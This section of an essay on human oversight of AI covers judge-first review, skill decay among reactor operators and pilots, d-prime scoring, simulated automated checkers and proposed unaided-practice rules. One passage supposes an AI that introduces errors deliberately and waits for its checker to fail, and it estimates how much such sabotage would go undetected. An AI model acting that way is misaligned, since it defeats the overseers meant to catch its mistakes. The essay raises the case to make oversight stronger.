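The most obvious objection to judging first is that workers must do the task themselves before using a tool meant to save them the effort. In the two experiments with medical professionals, the added time was modest. The judge-first doctors averaged 688 seconds per case and the AI-first doctors 631, a difference that could be due to chance. Excluding six judge-first doctors who had not followed the instructions raised the gap to 92 seconds, or about 15 percent. The veterinary radiologists took about the same time in either order.

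However, everyone in these experiments had to examine the case anyway. Judging first would take much more work if a programmer had to write a program before seeing the AI's version. The programmer could instead list the likely failures and the tests the program must pass, then look at the code. This would give the programmer something independent to compare the code with, though these experiments did not test whether such a partial judgement is enough.

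Judging first can also lead to worse work when time is short. In the essay experiment, people with only ten minutes did worse if they had to start alone. If an employer adds this step without reducing the number of cases, workers may rush their first judgements and have little time to reconsider them.

Workers may resent a procedure that treats every case alike. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which people with expertise in psychology or computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about focusing on borderline cases or the AI's known weaknesses. A rule that workers judge before seeing the AI's answer could similarly cover only high-stakes cases, plus a random sample of the rest to catch unexpected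 mistakes.

### First judgements entered as a formality

Workers can also enter a first judgement without thinking. A radiologist who must enter a finding before seeing the AI's answer could type "normal" every time, then copy the AI. The superficial reasons students wrote for Tao and colleagues show how easily this happens. *Who Does What?* (2026), a study of the roles people give AI in decisions, notes that some researchers have found that forcing functions worsen automation bias, and mentions alert fatigue among doctors.

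Sometimes the software shows part of the AI's answer before the worker has made a judgement. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, radiologists could see the AI's "normal" label in the list of waiting examinations before they opened any of them. Some read all the "normal" examinations together and then switched to other software for the rest. Their judgement could not be fully independent, because they knew the AI's label before they saw the images. A judge-first procedure has to hide such labels as well as the AI's full report.

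Defenders of judging first can reply that recording first answers makes it easier to detect workers who enter them without thinking. If a radiologist's first answers are almost always "normal", or are much less accurate than the final ones, a manager can see this and ask why. The software can also lock the first answer so that nobody can change it after seeing the AI's. But managers should be careful about punishing wrong first answers, because workers who fear punishment might consult an AI before answering, and many could do so by opening another chatbot on their phone.

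## How much unaided practice would human oversight need?

Recording a judgement before seeing the AI's answer does little good if the judgement is poor. Employers who rely on people to catch an AI's mistakes therefore need to keep their unaided skill high enough to do so, and to notice when it declines. Regulators have dealt with this problem for decades in nuclear power and aviation, where people mostly supervise automated systems but must be able to take over.

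### Rules that already require practice

Under the US Code of Federal Regulations' *Subpart F—Licenses*, operators of nuclear power reactors must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every calendar quarter. That is 56 or 60 hours, about 11 percent of a full-time quarter. Operators who fall short must work 40 hours under a colleague's direction before resuming their duties. All operators also take an annual operating test and rehearse a long list of emergencies, on a simulator where necessary. They practise responding to a loss of coolant or electrical power every year, and to the malfunction of an automatic control system at least every two years.

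The shifts alone would not preserve the skills that automation replaces, because operators can complete a shift with the automatic controls running. The tests and rehearsed emergencies are closer to an AI-free session.

Airline pilots have a lighter minimum. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Pilot qualification* requires them to have made three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft, or in a suitable simulator, within the past 90 days. Pilots who miss the minimum must make three takeoffs and landings under the supervision of a check pilot, including one takeoff with a simulated engine failure. The check pilot must then certify their proficiency.

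Three takeoffs and landings involve little flying by hand. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airlines, reported an increase in manual handling errors. Its *Manual Flight Operations* (2013) encouraged airlines to give pilots more chances to fly manually, such as when their workload was low, but did not require it. *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), an audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, concluded that the FAA was not well placed to tell how often airline pilots flew by hand and had not determined whether its advice had made any difference.

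The auditors also cited a 2010 study that scored pilots' manual flying out of 5, with a 4 needed to meet the FAA's standards. Average scores ranged from 2.4 for holding patterns to 3.2 for takeoffs. Working airline pilots must meet the 90-day minimum, and if these pilots had met it, it was not enough to keep them proficient.

Monitoring, which is closer to what people do when they oversee AI, had received even less attention. Only 5 of the 19 simulator training plans the auditors reviewed specifically mentioned it. FAA inspectors told the auditors they did not know how to assess monitoring, beyond listening for the call-outs pilots make to each other.

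Regulators still only recommend manual flying. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) advises airlines to identify suitable opportunities for it on ordinary flights. *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), a bulletin from the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), reports that some airlines require full automation except at takeoff and landing, while others encourage pilots to disconnect it whenever possible. The agency wants airlines to use flight data to weigh the benefits of manual flying against its drawbacks.

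The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, sets no comparable minimum for the people who oversee AI. According to Gan and Gan, Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee the systems the law classes as high-risk, and Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Mitchell and colleagues add that overseers should be able to spot anomalies, stay alert to automation bias and override the system. But the Act does not specify how overseers should stay competent once AI does the routine work, or how to verify that they have. For example, a hospital could appoint an excellent radiologist to oversee its AI and not check, even five years later, whether the radiologist's skills had declined.

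### How to measure a checker's skill

An employer can't judge reviewers by their detection rate alone, because someone who flags every item will catch every error. Gan and Gan use a measure called d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), which also takes false alarms into account:

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z is 0 for 50 percent, 1.282 for 90 percent and −1.645 for 5 percent. A reviewer who catches 90 percent of errors and wrongly flags 5 percent of correct items therefore has:

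d′ = 1.282 − (−1.645) = about 2.93

Like the effect size d, d′ is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations. It compares how suspicious faulty items and correct items look to a reviewer on average. A reviewer who flags 90 percent of both faulty and correct items has a d′ of zero, which is no better than guessing.

The measure can also show what people and an automated checker achieve together. If they pick up independent evidence and use it well, their squared d′ values add up. Suppose reviewers who catch half of all errors at a 5 percent false-alarm rate (d′ = 1.645) start using a checker with a d′ of 2.5:

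combined d′ = √(1.645² + 2.5²) = √8.96 = 2.99

With the checker, reviewers should catch about 91 percent of errors at the same false-alarm rate. If they catch only 80 percent, their combined d′ is about 2.5, no better than the checker's alone. Either they are deferring to the checker or they notice only what it has already found. An employer who tested reviewers with and without the checker could therefore tell whether they lack skill or have it but don't use it.

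### Why a better checker can leave weaker people

Gan and Gan model an organisation whose staff check work using an automated checker that sometimes fails. Staff lose skill over time unless they practise or train, so the organisation weighs the cost of practice against the harm from uncaught errors.

As the checker improves, fewer errors remain for people to find, so the same practice prevents less harm. The organisation then has less reason to pay for human skill and cuts practice, which leaves its staff less prepared when the checker fails.

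The table gives results for three versions of the checker after each has worked without interruption for a long time. All the figures come from a simulation, not real organisations.

| Automated checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | Errors caught ten periods later, still without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100 percent | 86.8 percent | 75.0 percent | 77.8 percent |
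| Middle | 31 percent | 91.1 percent | 50.0 percent | 74.6 percent |
| Strongest | None | 99.3 percent | 21.5 percent | 71.5 percent |

The organisation with the strongest checker has less skilled staff than the one with the weakest, but its choice is reasonable. Equally skilled staff would raise detection while the checker works only from 99.3 to about 99.9 percent. Over a long simulated history, with the checker out of action a fifth of the time, the organisation with the strongest checker misses 8.8 percent of errors, compared with 15.0 percent for the one with the weakest. During the failures, however, it misses more errors than the other organisation, 41.3 percent compared with 23.0 percent.

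The organisations in the table bear the full cost of missed errors. If customers or patients bear part of it, an employer has even less reason to pay for practice. With the middle checker, an organisation that bears only 30 percent of the cost catches 23 percent of errors when the checker first fails, compared with 50 percent for one that bears the full cost.

Gan and Gan chose the costs, failure rates and speed of skill loss for illustration, so the size of these gaps shouldn't guide staffing decisions. The direction of the gaps applies more broadly, but only if the checker replaces human skill. Some tools make expertise more valuable. For example, a program that highlights an odd pattern in a company's accounts might be useful only to someone who can work out what the pattern means. A better program could then justify more training.

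The model also assumes that the organisation knows when the checker has failed and starts rebuilding skill immediately. That is why the gap between the strongest and weakest checkers shrinks from about 53 points to 6 after ten periods. If the checker failed without anyone noticing, staff would keep trusting it and nobody would start retraining.

### How much skill to hold in reserve

Training takes time, so if an organisation retrains its staff only after the checker fails, they continue to lose skill until the training takes effect.

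Gan and Gan illustrate this with a team that loses 10 percent of its skill each period and whose new training first helps four periods after a failure. They measure skill as d′ squared, minus the level that people without specialist training would reach. If the team needs a skill level of 1 and starts with exactly that, it falls to 0.90, then 0.81, then 0.729 before the training helps. To stay at or above 1 throughout, it has to start with:

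starting skill = 1 ÷ 0.9³ = 1 ÷ 0.729 = 1.372

The exponent is three because the team makes its first decisions before it has lost anything. If training took eight periods to help, the team would need to start at 1 ÷ 0.9⁷, or about 2.09.

The same calculation applies to the target of catching 90 percent of errors at a 5 percent false-alarm rate. With the untrained skill level from Gan and Gan's simulation, a team that started at exactly 90 percent would catch about 81 percent by the fourth period. To still catch 90 percent then, it would have to start at about 96 percent.

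The loss rate and period length are also hypothetical here. The team would need a smaller reserve if checking by hand during the failure kept its members in practice, which seems likely, or if newly trained colleagues were already due to join. An employer can look up how long past trainees took to become competent, but would have to test the same people repeatedly to learn how fast they lose skill.

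### Alternatives to human reserves

If an organisation has other ways to stay safe when its checker fails, it may not need to maintain much human skill. Gan and Gan accept that the necessary reserve of skill could be small or even zero.

Pausing the work is the simplest alternative. A company can often postpone a software update for a day so that nobody has to check it without the usual tools, but a hospital can't postpone reading an emergency scan. Pausing also requires someone to notice that the checker has failed.

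Reviewers could also flag anything that looks slightly suspicious. In the simulation, raising the false-alarm rate from 5 to 20 percent lifts the organisation with the strongest checker from 21.5 to 50.6 percent detection when it first fails, without any additional skill. Suppose it has 1,000 software changes to check, 50 of them faulty:

additional errors caught = 50 × (0.506 − 0.215) = about 15

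additional false alarms = 950 × (0.20 − 0.05) = about 143

Someone would have to investigate roughly ten more false alarms for each additional error caught. That would be worthwhile if an error could shut down a hospital's computers, but not if it would misplace a button on a website.

A second automated checker could take over when the first one fails. This works best if the two make different mistakes, but two AI models that rely on the same incorrect reference material may both miss the same error. Adding AI reviewers also may not reduce the burden on human reviewers. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), which surveyed people who review code, found no evidence that using AI for review removes the difficulty of handling more changes. The survey can't show cause and effect, and the paper's interviews suggest that teams may adopt AI reviewers because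 they already have too much to review.

Human checks may add little where AI outperforms people. Reviewers could make results worse by overruling correct answers, as in the hypothetical error count for judge-first procedures. An employer in this situation might prevent more harm by spending money on a better automated checker than on unaided practice for reviewers.

This argument is persuasive when mistakes are accidental and the checker rarely fails. It is weaker if an AI might introduce errors deliberately, since it could wait until the checker failed. Gan and Gan point out that the organisation with the strongest checker misses 8.8 percent of errors on average, but 78.5 percent when the checker first fails after a long period of normal operation.

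To catch 99 percent of such attempts unaided, with a 5 percent false-alarm rate, staff would need enough practice to build more than six times the skill that the organisation with the middle checker maintains. Against an AI like this, organisations would probably have to rely mostly on pausing the work or on a second checker.

### A company where people reviewed less

One software company cut back on human review without an obvious drop in quality. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of its developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling output with AI, measured by the number of code changes each engineer completed. By April 2026 the average developer submitted 44 changes a month, up from 21 in early 2025.

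Human reviewers could not keep up. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19 to 84 percent. People also wrote comments on only about 21 percent of changes, down from 39 percent. Since the company's total output of changes had roughly tripled, the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. For every 100 changes submitted before:

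without human review before = 100 × 0.11 = 11

without human review afterwards = 310 × 0.32 = 99

Yet the share of changes that reversed an earlier change did not rise. If people had been catching many serious faults that AI reviewers missed, reversals should have become more common once people reviewed less. This is some evidence that much of the lost human review had not been preventing the kind of faults that developers quickly notice and undo.

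It doesn't show that human review is unnecessary. Developers reverse a change only after someone notices a problem, and a security hole can go unnoticed for years. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. The number of reversals can also grow while their share of all changes stays stable. The researchers estimate that reversals per developer rose about 1.4-fold, less than the 1.8-fold rise in all changes, so there were still more faults to deal with.

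People still reviewed about two-thirds of the changes, and the company may have directed them to the riskiest ones. The study had no comparison group in which people kept reviewing nearly everything.

He and colleagues also did not test what the reviewers could do without AI, so the study can't show how well they would have coped if the AI reviewer had failed. The typical reviewer commented on only about three changes a month, as before, but approved roughly twice as many without comment. If approving a change without comment involves little careful checking, reviewers got no more practice even though they handled far more code.

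### Turning the class assignment into a work rule

Gan and Gan suggest that organisations could adapt the reactor rules for people who check automated work. The result would look much like an AI-free class assignment with a test added. For a team of ten people who review AI-written code, the rule might have three parts:

- Each month, every reviewer checks ten real changes without AI, then compares notes with a colleague and the AI reviewer.
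- Twice a year, every reviewer checks 50 unfamiliar changes without AI. Someone has planted errors in ten of them and carefully verified the other 40.
- Anyone who misses more than three of the ten planted errors works alongside a senior colleague until they pass a new test.

The monthly cases are formative, like an ungraded draft in a class. Reviewers practise and soon find out what they missed. Managers should not use these cases to judge anyone's performance. The twice-yearly test is summative, so someone should supervise it.

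Reviewers need both regular unaided practice and a test, because they could complete their ten cases every month and still get worse, and a test without regular practice might only reveal the decline. The employer should also record how much unaided work people do. The FAA could not tell how much manual flying pilots did.

The test should also count false alarms, because a reviewer could otherwise pass by flagging everything. A limit of five false alarms among the 40 correct changes would be reasonable. The planted errors should resemble plausible AI mistakes, such as a missing security check in code that otherwise runs correctly. Even then, a good score shows only that reviewers can find the kinds of errors someone thought to plant. The test should also include unfamiliar kinds of work, because an automated checker may fail on work it wasn't designed to handle.

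With only ten planted errors, luck affects who passes. A reviewer who normally catches 90 percent of errors would fail this test about 1 percent of the time, while one who normally catches half would pass about 17 percent of the time. A reviewer who only just passes should therefore take another test soon.

The team's combined result is more informative, since it covers 100 planted errors and 400 correct changes. For a team that catches half of all errors at a 5 percent false-alarm rate, Gan and Gan put the standard error of d′ at 0.16 with a test of this size. The rough 95 percent confidence interval is:

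1.645 ± (2 × 0.16) = 1.33 to 1.97

At the same false-alarm rate, that corresponds to catching between 37 and 63 percent of errors. The test could easily distinguish this team from one that catches 90 percent, but it could miss a modest decline over six months.

The rule would take a noticeable but manageable amount of time. If each monthly case takes 20 minutes longer without AI, and each test case takes 10 minutes, the annual total for one reviewer is:

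practice = 12 × 10 × 20 = 2,400 minutes, or 40 hours

tests = 2 × 50 × 10 = 1,000 minutes, or about 17 hours

Together they would take about 3 percent of an 1,800-hour working year. Preparing realistic test cases and supervising people who fail would take more time.

Ten cases a month is only a starting point, because no study shows how many are enough. An employer should decide what reviewers must be able to catch, then adjust the amount of practice based on their test results. If scores fall despite regular practice, as detection did among the Polish doctors, better feedback may help more than additional cases.

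*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes a related rule for companies that build the most advanced AI. An independent auditor chooses a piece of research or software, and the people responsible have to explain it at short notice. They can use AI to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or answer questions for them. If they don't understand it well enough, the company has to pause any release that depends on it until they do.

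These audits resemble the interviews in which programming students had to explain their code. Nobody has yet shown that the audits make AI development safer. They also test a different ability than the planted errors do, since someone who can explain how a program works might still overlook a mistake in it, and a reviewer might spot the mistake without understanding the whole program. A company that relies on people to oversee AI-written software probably needs both abilities.

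Audits of a few randomly chosen projects can reveal a widespread problem. If the people responsible for a quarter of all projects would fail, the chance that 17 audits find at least one failure is:

1 − 0.75¹⁷ = about 99 percent

If only 5 percent would fail, the company would need 90 audits to be as sure of finding one. Bodkin and colleagues therefore suggest that auditors also look for warning signs, such as code that people have barely reviewed.

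They also want companies to keep audit failures out of performance reviews. The same protection would suit the work rule, because reviewers who fear for their jobs have a reason to hide their weaknesses. But the employer still has to stop anyone who fails a test from approving changes alone. If most of the team failed, there might be nobody left to supervise the others. The employer would then have to bring in qualified reviewers from elsewhere, or have the AI produce less until people could check its work properly.
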